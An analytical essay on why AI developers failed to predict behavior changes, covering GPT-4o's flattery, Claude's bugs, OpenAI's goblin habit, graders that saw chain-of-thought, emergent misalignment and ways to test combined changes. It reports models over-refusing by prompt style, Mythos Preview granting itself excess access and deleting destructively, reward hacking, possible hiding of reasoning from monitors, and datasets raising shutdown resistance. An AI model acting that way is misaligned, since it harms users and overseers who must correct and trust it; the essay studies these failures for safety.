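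Every example in such datasets can be correct. But if 900 of the 1,000 training prompts written in a certain style are dangerous and deserve a refusal, a model can learn to refuse prompts because of their style, although no single example teaches this. A reviewer who checks examples one at a time will not find the fault, because it is in the proportions.

Anthropic writes that it showed these features causally affected the refusal rate. This is stronger evidence than finding the features in many refused prompts, because the model might have refused those prompts due to their subject. Anthropic then corrected the balance without adding any examples about AI safety research. It doesn't describe the features, name the affected models or give refusal rates before and after, so outsiders can follow the method but can't judge how large the effect was.

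Anthropic is less certain about the cause of a more serious problem. When staff first tried Mythos Preview internally, the model sometimes gave itself more access than it should have had, deleted things destructively or did more than anyone had asked. Anthropic had seen loosely similar behavior in training, where the model found improper ways to score well, but staff did not know how that behavior would carry over to real work. The company writes that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it decided to deploy the model internally.

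Anthropic thinks an important cause was that too few of its RL environments (simulated tasks in which a model acts and receives a score) covered situations where such conduct could be penalized. Mistakes in building some environments may also have contributed. The company checks environments for loopholes before training and had fixed many, but it knows some faulty ones got through.

To fix this, Anthropic added environments that penalize these actions and give no reward for finishing the task. If finishing also earned a reward, a model could score highest by breaking the rules in ways the grader would miss. Anthropic attributes the improvement in later versions to generalization, because the new environments did not copy the situations in which the problems had occurred. It does not single out one change as the cause, so this explanation is more tentative than the one for the refusals.

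### Graders that saw the model's reasoning

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed a different kind of mistake, in which they found the faulty training before they found any behavior it caused. A model's chain of thought, or CoT, is the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers can check this text for signs of cheating, so Anthropic tries to keep it away from the code that assigns rewards. A grader that reads an admission of cheating will probably lower the score. Training then discourages both cheating and admitting to it, and a model that cheats without saying so is harder to catch.

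Anthropic found that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The error affected only tasks using a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of STEM problems. Training for two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the same error, but Anthropic does not give percentages for them.

It had also made a similar mistake before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (2026), a critical essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a separate error in Opus 4.6 that exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The essay argues that inspecting 100 random samples of the reward code's input would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples contain reasoning that should not be there, the chance that 100 of them contain none is about 1 in 4,000. But to have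 a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one sample in 10,000, someone would have to inspect about 30,000 samples.

An automatic test suggested in the essay would work on a larger scale. A program takes a finished answer, changes only the reasoning and has it scored again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader must be reading the reasoning. Both this test and the check that would have caught the reversed sign in GPT-2's training compare two scores whose correct relation is known in advance.

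Anthropic does not know how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. One commenter on the essay doubted that it had any effect, because in a task such as filling in a spreadsheet the grader only has to check the result. Someone replied that a reward model may still give an answer a lower score if the reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. Anthropic reports that preference models, a kind of reward model, were given the reasoning in some cases, which lends the reply some support.

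Anthropic's reported tests can't settle the question. One of them gives a model a secret side task and measures how often the model completes it without giving itself away. In cases with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. But Mythos Preview is also much more capable than the earlier models. And if those models include Opus 4.6, which had the same training error, the error alone doesn't explain the rise well.

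OpenAI measured the effect of its own mistake more directly. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, assessed the company's findings in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had built a system to detect this kind of error, ran it on past training runs, and found that some graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. GPT-5.4 Thinking's training used the affected grader for 1.5% of scored answers.

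OpenAI looked for damage in two ways. Staff compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not, and found no easily measured difference in the scores. They also tracked a "monitorability" score, which measures how well a second model can detect certain behavior by reading the reasoning, and it stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. For GPT-5.4 Instant, they repeated the training without the error and got the same monitorability score. They did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI never published a controlled rerun of this kind for the goblins or for GPT-4o's flattery.

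The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agrees that the error probably did little harm, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the reviewer would otherwise have had. The remaining concern is about rare cases. Two graders that never see the reasoning may disagree on 3% of answers because their instructions differ slightly. With that much noise, OpenAI's comparison would miss a grader whose scores changed in 1% of cases because of the reasoning.

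The review gives an example in which a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected answers and the grader marks down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same. The review gives the rate for GPT-5.4 Thinking as 15 in every 100,000 answers, but 1.5% of answers were affected, and 0.1% of that is only 1.5 in 100,000. The argument may still hold, because training runs at large companies are enormous and OpenAI does not publish their size. The reviewer estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the mistake in training made the models hide something like this.

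In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded models on their reasoning to see how soon it became misleading. All but one of these experiments graded the reasoning in more samples than the error had in any released model, and the properties staff measured did not change substantially. This is good evidence about those properties. The reviewer would like the same experiments run on rare admissions of bad intentions, which might disappear sooner.

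According to a section of the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card that OpenAI revised in April 2026, the finished model's reasoning was somewhat less useful for monitoring than GPT-5 Thinking's, but slightly more useful than GPT-5.2 Thinking's. The score fell substantially in two groups of tests. Staff read the failures and concluded that much of the decline came from mismatched grading in the tests. The company will leave one whole group and part of the other out of future cards until it has improved them. That may be justified, but in the meantime readers will lose the measurements that had shown a decline.

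Correcting the reward code does not remove reasoning habits that models have already learned. Early on, Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with transcripts from older models, which had learned from still older ones. The earliest of these had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood's reviewer notes that OpenAI also sometimes trains models on their predecessors' output. A habit of leaving things out could therefore pass from one model to the next, as the goblin habit may have. It would be much harder to find, because staff can search training data for "goblin" but not for a thought that a model left out.

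## Why knowledge of the parts did not give foresight

In most of these cases, an engineer could have explained the change to a colleague in a few minutes. The table compares what the developers knew with what they missed.

| Case | Change | What the developer knew | What it missed | Who noticed first | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Code cleanup | The formula for the reward | A reversed sign | The researchers | One night |
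| Gemini images, February 2024 | Tuning to show a range of people | Common failings of image generators | Requests for which a range is wrong | Users | Up to three weeks |
| ChatGPT's nonsense, February 2024 | Optimization of serving code | The purpose of the optimization | Wrong results on some GPUs | Probably users | Hours |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Reward from users' clicks, memory, fresher data | Each change looked good alone | Their joint effect on flattery | Some testers, then users | Three days after the rollout began |
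| Grok, July 2025 | Update to code that prepares input | The text of the old instructions | Their return, and their effect on replies | Probably users | Within 16 hours |
| Claude, August 2025 | New servers, TPU settings, sampling code | The precision problem that the new sampling code fixed | A routing error, a misconfiguration, a hidden compiler bug | Users | 8 to 30 days |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Less reasoning effort, cleared reasoning, word limits | The small loss from less effort | Users' annoyance, a bug in the clearing, a 3% drop on one test | Users | 4 to 34 days |
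| Goblins, 2025 to 2026 | Reward for a nerdy personality | The style it should encourage | Its taste for creatures, and the spread of the habit | Users and a safety researcher | About four months |
| Graders that saw reasoning, 2026 | Reward code with a technical error | That graders should not see the reasoning | That some of them did | Staff | Several models later |

The last column gives the days until the first fix for Claude and Claude Code. For the goblins, it gives the days from OpenAI's first count of the word to the discovery of the cause.

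How quickly people discovered a problem depended mostly on how strange the output looked, and little on how complicated the cause was. Nonsense from ChatGPT was obvious within hours, although the fault was in low-level code for particular chips. The goblins came from a single reward but took longer to notice, because one goblin in an answer looks like a joke.

### Parts that depend on one another

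*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues that machine learning systems mix their inputs so thoroughly that nobody can improve one part in isolation. If one input's values change, retraining may alter the weight the model gives to all the others. The paper calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applies it to settings, sampling methods and data selection as well as to inputs.

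Engineers limit unexpected behavior in ordinary software by specifying what a component must return, so that the rest of the program can rely on it. Sculley and colleagues point out that developers turn to machine learning precisely when they can't write down the behavior they want, so they have no full specification to enforce.

Improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. Suppose a weather service averages two models, one of which guesses 2 degrees too high and the other 2 degrees too low. The average is right. If an engineer halves the first model's error, the average becomes half a degree too low. Similarly, Anthropic's correct fix to its sampling code did harm in August 2025 because the workaround it replaced had also been compensating for a compiler bug.

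The paper anticipates some of the other cases. It warns about unused experimental code left in a system, and gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because such code behaved unexpectedly. Grok's retired instructions are a similar case. The paper also warns about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. OpenAI reused rollouts from one model as training examples for the next, so a reward for one ChatGPT personality could influence a model that never offered that personality. OpenAI doesn't say whether the people who designed the reward knew where the rollouts would go.

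Such reuse also creates a feedback loop. Sculley and colleagues say that feedback loops make a model's behavior hard to predict before release, and that slow loops are harder to detect. The goblin loop was slow, with mentions of goblins increasing over several releases.

Coupling explains much less about the other cases. GPT-2's reversed sign was a plain coding error, and the score would have been just as wrong in a program with no other parts. Google's tuning produced images of Black Vikings without a second change. Anthropic measured the downside of lower reasoning effort in advance but misjudged its customers. Claude's faults in August 2025 did involve coupling, but it was between pieces of ordinary software, since the model's weights did not change. Engineers knew about that kind of coupling long before machine learning.

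CACE is also too broad to serve as a forecast. An update with 20 changes contains 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more changes. Most of these combinations must be harmless, or no company could ship an update. The paper draws on Google's experience but reports no measurements, and it gives no way to tell which combinations are harmful. An engineer who took it seriously in April 2025 would have known that separate tests of the thumbs reward, the memory changes and the new data were not enough, but would not have known to look for flattery.

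### Does complexity make accidents inevitable?

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow made the stronger claim that in some systems, accidents are inevitable and nobody can foresee them. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains that his theory depends on two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time or slack to recover. In a system with both, small independent failures can combine and get out of control before the operators understand them.

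Perrow's example of complexity without tight coupling is a university, where a substitute can teach for an absent professor and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. Training at a chatbot company is more tightly coupled, because one automatic step follows another. GPT-2's faulty run continued to the end because everyone who could have stopped it was asleep. The company usually has more slack after release. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o and restored it in about a day. It had less slack with the goblins, because GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause.

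The August 2025 bugs in Claude fit Perrow's theory most closely. Three independent faults overlapped, and a routine load-balancing change made one of them much worse. Anthropic writes that each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. Engineers facing such reports have much the same problem as operators who see contradictory readings on a control panel.

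GPT-4o's update fits Perrow's account less well, because he wrote about failures and no part of the update is known to have failed. The thumbs signal measured what users liked, and training made the model produce more of that. Dulac and colleagues note that accidents can also happen when components all work as designed but interact unsafely. A related article, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015), criticizes both Perrow's school and its main rivals for confusing reliability with safety. Even if the thumbs signal measured approval reliably, maximizing it could still be unsafe.

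Perrow was also suspicious of safety devices, since they add parts that can fail. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Safety measures also backfired, less severely, in two of the AI cases. The labelers' rule against explicit text led GPT-2's reversed training to reward such text. Anthropic's workaround of December 2024 protected Claude's users for eight months, but it also hid the compiler bug until an engineer removed the workaround.

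The best-known reply to Perrow comes from research on organizations with very good safety records. According to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini (1991) studied American air traffic control, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and the power grid of Pacific Gas and Electric, which included a nuclear plant. They argued that these organizations ran complex, tightly coupled technologies far more reliably than should have been possible in theory. Such organizations agree that safety comes first, learn from near misses, let people on the spot act within a strong common culture, and build in ample redundancy.

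Dulac and colleagues don't think this refutes Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake. The researchers themselves also wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which, if true, means the systems are not complex in Perrow's sense.

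This objection applies even more strongly to AI developers. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has near-complete technical knowledge of how a large model will respond to a new reward. Stable procedures are also rare because the product keeps changing. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many smaller adjustments. Bourrier (2011) warns that both theories cover few cases, since Perrow defined his accidents narrowly and the original high-reliability organizations worked under a strict requirement not to fail. No chatbot company has had to meet that requirement.

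The engineers accept Perrow's diagnosis but reject his conclusion that the most dangerous of these systems should not exist, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy. Designers can also remove unnecessary complexity, separate parts that don't need to interact, and limit the damage from causes they haven't thought of. Lifeboats limit the damage whatever sinks the ship, and OpenAI's stored copy of the previous GPT-4o served the same purpose. Anthropic removed a source of surprises when it replaced the approximate search for likely tokens with an exact one, and accepted a small loss of speed.

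These cases cannot show that accidents were inevitable, because a list of accidents leaves out the systems that ran without one. Some of them show that Perrow's stronger claim, that nobody can foresee such accidents, goes too far. Several of GPT-4o's testers, for example, disliked its behavior before the release.

### What the reward leaves open

Even a developer with a complete description of the data, the code and the rewards may not know how far a learned habit will extend. In the simplified model of how the goblins spread, for example, *a* is the tendency to use creature words in any conversation, *b* is the extra effect of the Nerdy instructions, and the reward depends only on their sum. If training has to raise the sum by 1, it can add 1 to *b* and leave ordinary conversations unchanged, add 1 to *a* and change them all, or split the increase in any other way, and the reward is the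 same in every case.

A KL penalty on ordinary conversations would favor the first solution, because it penalizes every unnecessary change. But the penalty only applies to prompts in the training mixture, and real training stops well short of the optimum. The solution the network reaches therefore depends on its internal structure and on what it learned earlier, and no document describes either in a form an engineer can read.

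In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The examples contained no opinions and no talk of harming anyone. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some gave malicious advice, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

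According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on insecure code made the model malicious in conversation, but training on secure code did not, and neither did training on insecure code with an educational purpose. In the educational version, the user asks for the vulnerable code, for example to teach a class about security. The assistant's code is equally insecure in both versions, and only the request differs. The model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant would add a security hole without being asked. A reviewer who checked the code line by line would have found the holes in both insecure datasets and had no reason to expect that only one would have this effect.

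In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code when a trigger phrase was present and secure code otherwise. The model was misaligned when it saw the trigger and almost never without it. The Nerdy prompt was also a kind of trigger, but the goblins also appeared without it. One plausible reason for the difference is that the code experiment included examples of correct behavior without the trigger. These kept a from changing, so training had to change b instead. OpenAI has not described any training that discouraged goblins in ordinary conversations.

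Later papers explain the effect differently. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets it as the erosion of a model's earlier safety training, a less alarming explanation than the creation of a new malicious character. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity associated with a toxic persona and reported that it strongly controlled the behavior. Both papers may describe the same change, since training that weakens a helpful character can strengthen an unpleasant one. The OpenAI team also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior.

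The strength of the effect varies a lot between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* reports that it was strongest in GPT-4o and one version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 20% figure comes from questions that Betley and colleagues selected, so it does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. The experiments show that testing is needed to find out how broadly a model will apply what it learned in training. Before the first such experiment, an engineer could not have predicted this by reading the full dataset.

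This explanation fits the goblins best. It also fits the GPT-2 summarizers that learned to copy and Anthropic's Claude, which learned to refuse prompts partly because of their style. It probably fits part of GPT-4o's flattery too, since a model rewarded for cheerful agreement in casual chats may also cheerfully agree with someone who has stopped taking medication. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would show that this happened with GPT-4o.

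Misrouted requests and a compiler that drops the most probable token have nothing to do with learning. The system prompt failures involved learning indirectly. xAI and Anthropic changed their prompts without training the models, but how a model responds to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" depends on its earlier training. An engineer can therefore know exactly what an instruction says without being able to predict how the model will respond.

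### Warnings, and versions that nobody inside was using

Some of the failures surprised people at the company less than the postmortems suggest. Before GPT-4o's update was released, testers had said that its manner was wrong, but OpenAI relied on favorable user data and released it anyway. OpenAI later admitted that it had reviewed the model's general behavior less robustly and less formally than the safety risks it tracked. A tester who found that the model helped with a biological weapon could have stopped the launch, but there was no comparable procedure for the testers who found it too eager to please.

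Dulac and colleagues describe how this happens in organizations that sincerely value safety. Safety usually conflicts with another of the organization's goals, and the pressure comes from many small signals. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA management said that safety came first, but NASA also gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a construction milestone for the Space Station. At OpenAI, the comparable signal was a set of measures showing that users liked the new model and came back more often.

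Anthropic's trouble with Claude Code had a more ordinary organizational cause. Many of its staff used an internal version to try out new features, so they were testing a future release while customers had problems with the current one. InfoQ (2026) lists these different builds among the reasons Anthropic missed all three faults, along with evaluations too narrow to catch a 3% drop. Moving staff to the public version solves this, but somebody still has to try the new features before customers get them.

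The organizational explanation also fits the Grok incident, since xAI had promised better checks on its prompts less than two months before the old instructions returned. It explains why GPT-2's faulty overnight run lasted as long as it did, but not the bug itself. It explains the goblins poorly, because staff followed up a researcher's suggestion and had little reason at the time to find the result alarming. It also explains Anthropic's compiler bug poorly, because nobody had warned the company about it.

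Better organization would have kept several of these models from reaching users, or removed them sooner, but it would not have made their behavior less surprising. If OpenAI had listened to its testers in April 2025, it would have kept the sycophantic model in the laboratory, but its researchers would still have had to explain sycophancy they hadn't expected.

### How predictable was it really?

Once a developer has named the cause of a failure, the effect tends to look obvious. People click thumbs up on flattery, so a model trained on those clicks will flatter them. A personality that jokes about a strange world will eventually mention goblins. But failures that didn't happen can be explained just as convincingly, and would look just as obvious now if they had happened. Fresher training data could have filled GPT-4o's answers with internet slang, and the memory feature could have made it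 bring up users' private lives at the wrong moment.

To guard against hindsight bias, Betley and colleagues surveyed other researchers before publishing. They showed them a list of possible results that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Without that survey, many readers would probably have felt they had known all along that training an assistant on bad code makes it behave badly. No developer has published a comparable record of what its staff expected before a release that later went wrong.

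Warnings are also hard to judge from incidents alone. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, 5 of them harmful, and its staff raise concerns about 90% of the harmful changes and 20% of the others. Someone who reads the five postmortems will find that employees had warned the company almost every time, and will conclude that managers ignored them. But the managers will have received about 204 warnings, of which 4 or 5 were right. These numbers are invented, and real testers may do much better. But to judge whether a company should have acted on a warning before a disaster, we also need to know how many other warnings were false alarms.

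Data on the many changes that went well could settle some of these arguments, but companies don't write postmortems about them. To find out whether rewards based on approval usually produce flattery, a researcher would need every case in which a company added such a reward, including those with no visible effect. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is one of the few published results from ordinary cases, and its team considered the mildest version acceptable.

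A change without a postmortem may have been harmless, but it may also have caused harm that nobody noticed or that someone noticed and kept quiet about. For example, OpenAI restored a version of GPT-4o that had no postmortem of its own, although it too was sycophantic, according to the New York Times.

Hindsight is therefore a reason to distrust confident claims that a company should have known, but it excuses some failures less than others. Google could have listed requests for historical images in an afternoon, and a two-line test would have caught GPT-2's reversed score. In both cases the developer could have stated the right result beforehand and checked for it without predicting what would go wrong. By contrast, no sensible list of tests written in 2025 would have included one for goblins.

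### The developer as witness

Almost everything in the table's third and fourth columns comes from the companies. They chose which incidents to explain, when to explain them and how much to reveal, and they had reasons to prefer some explanations. For example, a technical fault that engineers have already fixed is less embarrassing than a decision to ignore testers, and saying that "each change looked beneficial" makes a failure sound like bad luck.

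Anthropic's Claude Code postmortem is detailed but incomplete. The company told Fortune (2026) that the postmortem documented the causes "in full". It is much better than most, giving dates, version numbers and the exact wording of the faulty instruction. But it leaves out much of what an outsider would need to judge the size of each fault, and nobody outside the company can repeat its tests.

Outsiders have sometimes been able to check part of a company's account, with mixed results. Reporters found stronger internal objections to GPT-4o than OpenAI had described. Stella Laurenzo's session files confirm that Claude Code changed for one heavy user, but much of the change came too early to be explained by Anthropic's three causes. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI about the graders that saw reasoning. Other programmers have reproduced GPT-2's working training code, but nobody outside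 OpenAI has seen the bug. Nobody has independently checked OpenAI's account of the goblins, although the company had little reason to distort something so harmless.

Selection also distorts the table's fifth column, where users noticed first in most of the product failures. When a company's test catches a problem before release, the company fixes it and usually publishes nothing. The cases in the table are largely those that every test had missed, and companies had to explain them because the public had already seen the results. The column is therefore weak evidence that companies' own tests hardly work. Counting how often internal tests succeed would require records that no developer has released.

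For the same reason, the table probably contains too many conspicuous failures. The GPT-2 incident, the goblins and the exposed reasoning became known mainly because researchers chose to write about them. If a training change made a model slightly worse at telling users unwelcome truths, and users preferred it that way, neither they nor the company would have much reason to ask for a postmortem.

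### Working backward from the symptom

Despite these gaps, the accounts all show that engineers could often explain a behavior well using the same knowledge that had not let them predict it. OpenAI identified a reward it suspected of causing the goblins, xAI pointed to three lines in a prompt, and Anthropic traced missing words to the arithmetic of a particular chip. Engineers who understood their systems less well could not have found these explanations.

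Diagnosing a fault is easier than predicting it because the symptom is already known. Suppose an update contains 32 changes, one of which causes a fault. An engineer can undo half of them and see whether the fault remains, which rules out half of the changes. Five such tests identify the cause. To predict the fault, the engineer would have to consider what each change, and each combination of changes, might do to every kind of answer the model could give.

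Once OpenAI knew to look for the word "goblin", it could check which reward preferred rollouts that contained it. In principle, it could have run the same comparison for every word before anyone complained. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a 1% false-positive rate, the search would have produced about 500 false positives for each reward, along with many words that a playful personality is supposed to use. Someone would still have had to identify "goblin" as the word to worry about.

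Vague symptoms make even diagnosis slow. Claude's users first complained in August 2025 that its answers had become worse, which could have had many causes. Thai characters in an English answer narrowed the search a great deal. Anthropic says it was able to find the faults in Claude Code because of users who reported problems through its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. These users gave the engineers a precise description of what to explain, which the engineers could not have got from their knowledge of the system.

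The method of halving works badly if a fault needs several changes at once, because undoing any one of them seems to cure it. It also works badly if the fault disappears when an engineer turns on debugging tools, as Anthropic's compiler bug did. Testing a change in training may require a new training run at each step, which can be so expensive that the company settles for a likely explanation. xAI and Anthropic could remove lines from a prompt and test again at little cost. OpenAI has published no such test for GPT-4o's flattery or the goblins, so its explanations remain plausible accounts by people who know the pipeline well.

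Being confident in a diagnosis can lead to the next surprise. Anthropic's engineers correctly explained the missing tokens of December 2024, but they assumed the explanation was complete and removed the patch that was hiding the compiler bug.

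## Testing and predicting the effects of combined changes

Suppose an update contains five changes, and engineers can include or leave out each one. That allows 2⁵ = 32 different models. Five of them contain a single change, and ten contain exactly two. Engineers can rarely afford to train all 32, and the ones they choose determine which faults they can find.

### Which combinations to train

In an invented example with five changes, B is a reward for thumbs-up clicks and C is a memory feature. Together they raise a flattery score by 20 points, but neither has an effect alone. The other three changes have no effect.

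Testing each of the five changes alone takes five models, plus the unchanged model for comparison. All six models score 0, so every change passes, but the finished update, which combines the changes, scores 20.

Removing each change in turn from the finished update takes five more models. The score drops to 0 when either B or C is removed, and stays at 20 when A, D or E is removed. Together, the two sets of tests show that the flattery needs both B and C. Removal tests can also miss harmful changes. If A and D were a second harmful pair, and either pair were enough for the full 20 points, removing any one change would leave a harmful pair in place and the score at 20, so every change would appear harmless.

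Statisticians have a method that needs fewer tests, the fractional factorial design, which varies several factors at once in a planned pattern. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives the example of a floor wax with five ingredients, tested in 8 batches instead of 32. The table applies his pattern to the five changes. The tests cover every combination of A, B and C. D is included when B and C are both included or both left out, and E is included when either one or all three of A, B and C are included.

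| Model | A | B | C | D | E | Flattery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | yes | – | 0 |
| 2 | yes | – | – | yes | yes | 0 |
| 3 | – | yes | – | – | yes | 0 |
| 4 | yes | yes | – | – | – | 0 |
| 5 | – | – | yes | – | yes | 0 |
| 6 | yes | – | yes | – | – | 0 |
| 7 | – | yes | yes | yes | – | 20 |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 20 |

Each change is in four models and missing from the other four, so engineers can compare the two averages. The models with B average 10 and those without it average 0. The averages are the same for C and for D, even though D has no effect. D appears to matter because it is in both of the models that contain B and C together, which score 20 each. According to JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs*, small designs like this generally can't separate the effect of one factor from the joint effect of some pair. A ninth model trained with B and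 C but without D would still score 20, which would show that D isn't responsible.

A design with 16 models, made up of the five with one change, the ten with three changes and the finished update, avoids the problem. It can estimate the effect of every change and every pair, provided that effects needing three or more changes are negligible. ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* calls this assumption the sparsity of effects principle and says that it holds most of the time. This is a rule of thumb and may not hold for language models.

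The 16 models also give more precise estimates. Two training runs with the same recipe can produce somewhat different models, and comparing eight models with the other eight averages out much of that variation. If the variation is equal in every run, this comparison is nearly three times as precise as comparing one model with another.

### Forecasting from rare cases

Engineers can predict some combined effects by measuring each change separately, without testing a model that has all of them. In the earlier example of three harmless changes, each one multiplied the odds of flattery by about 20. An engineer who had measured each change could have multiplied the odds at the original rate of 0.03% by 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20) and forecast the final rate of 73%.

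Such low rates are hard to measure. In 100,000 answers from each model, an engineer would expect about 34 flattering answers from the unchanged model and 670 from each model with one change. With sampling error, the forecast for the full update would typically fall between 66% and 79%. Generating 100,000 answers costs far less than another training run, but the program that grades them must be very accurate. If it mistakes 1% of ordinary answers for flattery, it will wrongly flag about 1,000 of the unchanged model's answers, which would obscure the 34 or so real cases.

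The forecast also assumes that each change affects the odds independently of the others. It would miss the combined effect of B and C in the first example, because neither has any effect alone.

### When each test is a training run

Changes to a system prompt need no retraining, so a company could test all 32 combinations of five prompt lines on the same model. A change to rewards or training data may need a full post-training run for every combination. Even eight such runs may be too expensive, and an extra run to resolve an ambiguous result may not finish before the release.

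Companies can use smaller models for some of this work, but surprising effects carry over to other models less reliably. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for training datasets with unexpected effects on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained five other models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same data. Overall, 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five models. Among the datasets whose effects all three AI systems used as predictors had predicted wrongly, only 53% did.

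OpenAI may have been able to run a better experiment in April 2025 with little extra effort. Its engineers had already trained many versions of the GPT-4o update with slightly different recipes. If they had planned which changes went into each version, those models could have formed a fractional design. They would also have needed to measure flattery, which OpenAI's release checks did not score. In the goblin case, training one model without the Nerdy reward would probably have identified the cause, but only if someone had counted how often the models used the word "goblin".

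Any claim about what a method would have caught in these two cases is a judgment, because nobody has published a test of that method on the original models and data.

### Predicting habits from training data

Ye and colleagues cite a recent case in which a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills increased dishonesty. Anthropic took this into account when it trained Opus 4.8. To study such effects on a larger scale, the team built programs that search for ordinary-looking data with a chosen side effect. Each resulting dataset has about 150 questions and answers. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

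The search produced 6,575 datasets that each increased one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or talking as if it were the 19th century. The team then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose the behavior each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check made 168 predictions.

| | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
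| Named any behavior that the dataset increased | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Named the behavior the search was aiming for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because about 67% of the datasets made the trained model more likely to resist shutdown, and someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers beyond the intended behaviors were also "resisting shutdown". The second row is a fairer comparison, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did much better than the researchers there.

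The search had selected datasets whose effects were hard to predict, which made the task harder than usual, but participants could choose from a list of eight behaviors, which made it easier. An engineer preparing a release has no such list. Some datasets failed to produce their side effect when the team trained on them again. Each test involved a single small dataset, so the results don't show how well anyone could predict the combined effect of several datasets and rewards.

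*From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither people nor leading models could effectively identify the signals behind unintended behavior by reading the data before training. It proposes using the whole dataset to estimate a bias or safety score for the resulting model, and leaves finding individual bad examples to later work. *TuneAhead* (2026) forecasts how well a model will perform after fine-tuning, using statistics about the data and a short trial run. Its developers warn against using it as a safety filter.

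Another approach looks at the model's internal activity. Ye and colleagues list persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in July 2025 in work with Anthropic, among the methods that could screen training data. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait such as sycophancy, then prompt it to avoid the trait, and record its internal activity both times. The difference between the averages is a direction, v, associated with the trait. They can then score a dataset by averaging

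( h(x,y) − h(x,y₀) ) · v

Here x is a prompt, y is the answer in the training data and y₀ is the answer the model would have given on its own. The function h gives the model's average internal activity for an answer, and the dot product measures how far the difference points along v. A positive average suggests that training on the data will strengthen the trait. The model's own answer is subtracted because training on an answer no more flattering than its usual ones does little to change the model.

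In April 2025, OpenAI could have used this method to compare answers that users liked with answers they disliked, although the method was not published until three months later. The comparison would probably have shown that the thumbs signal favored flattery, but not how much flattery would remain after the other rewards took effect. The method would probably have missed the goblins, because someone would first have had to choose creature metaphors as a trait. A vector for playfulness would have shown that the Nerdy reward was working as planned.

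### Tracing a behavior back to its data

Similar measurements can help find the cause of a known fault. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) examines OLMo 2, an open model whose later training used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model refused some dangerous requests but complied when the user added harmless formatting instructions. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on these requests with its activity on the training pairs, and ranked the pairs by similarity.

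The researchers then checked the ranking by retraining the model. Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced the harmful behavior by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78%. The remaining harmful behavior may have come from lower-ranked examples or other parts of training.

This method would probably have helped OpenAI explain the goblins, especially if staff had applied it in November 2025, when they first counted the word. But once staff began looking, they found a suspected cause without it by auditing the rewards. For most of the four months, nobody investigated because nobody thought the habit was serious enough. For GPT-4o, staff could have used the method to test OpenAI's diagnosis after the release, but they would have needed to recognize the flattery before they could trace its cause.

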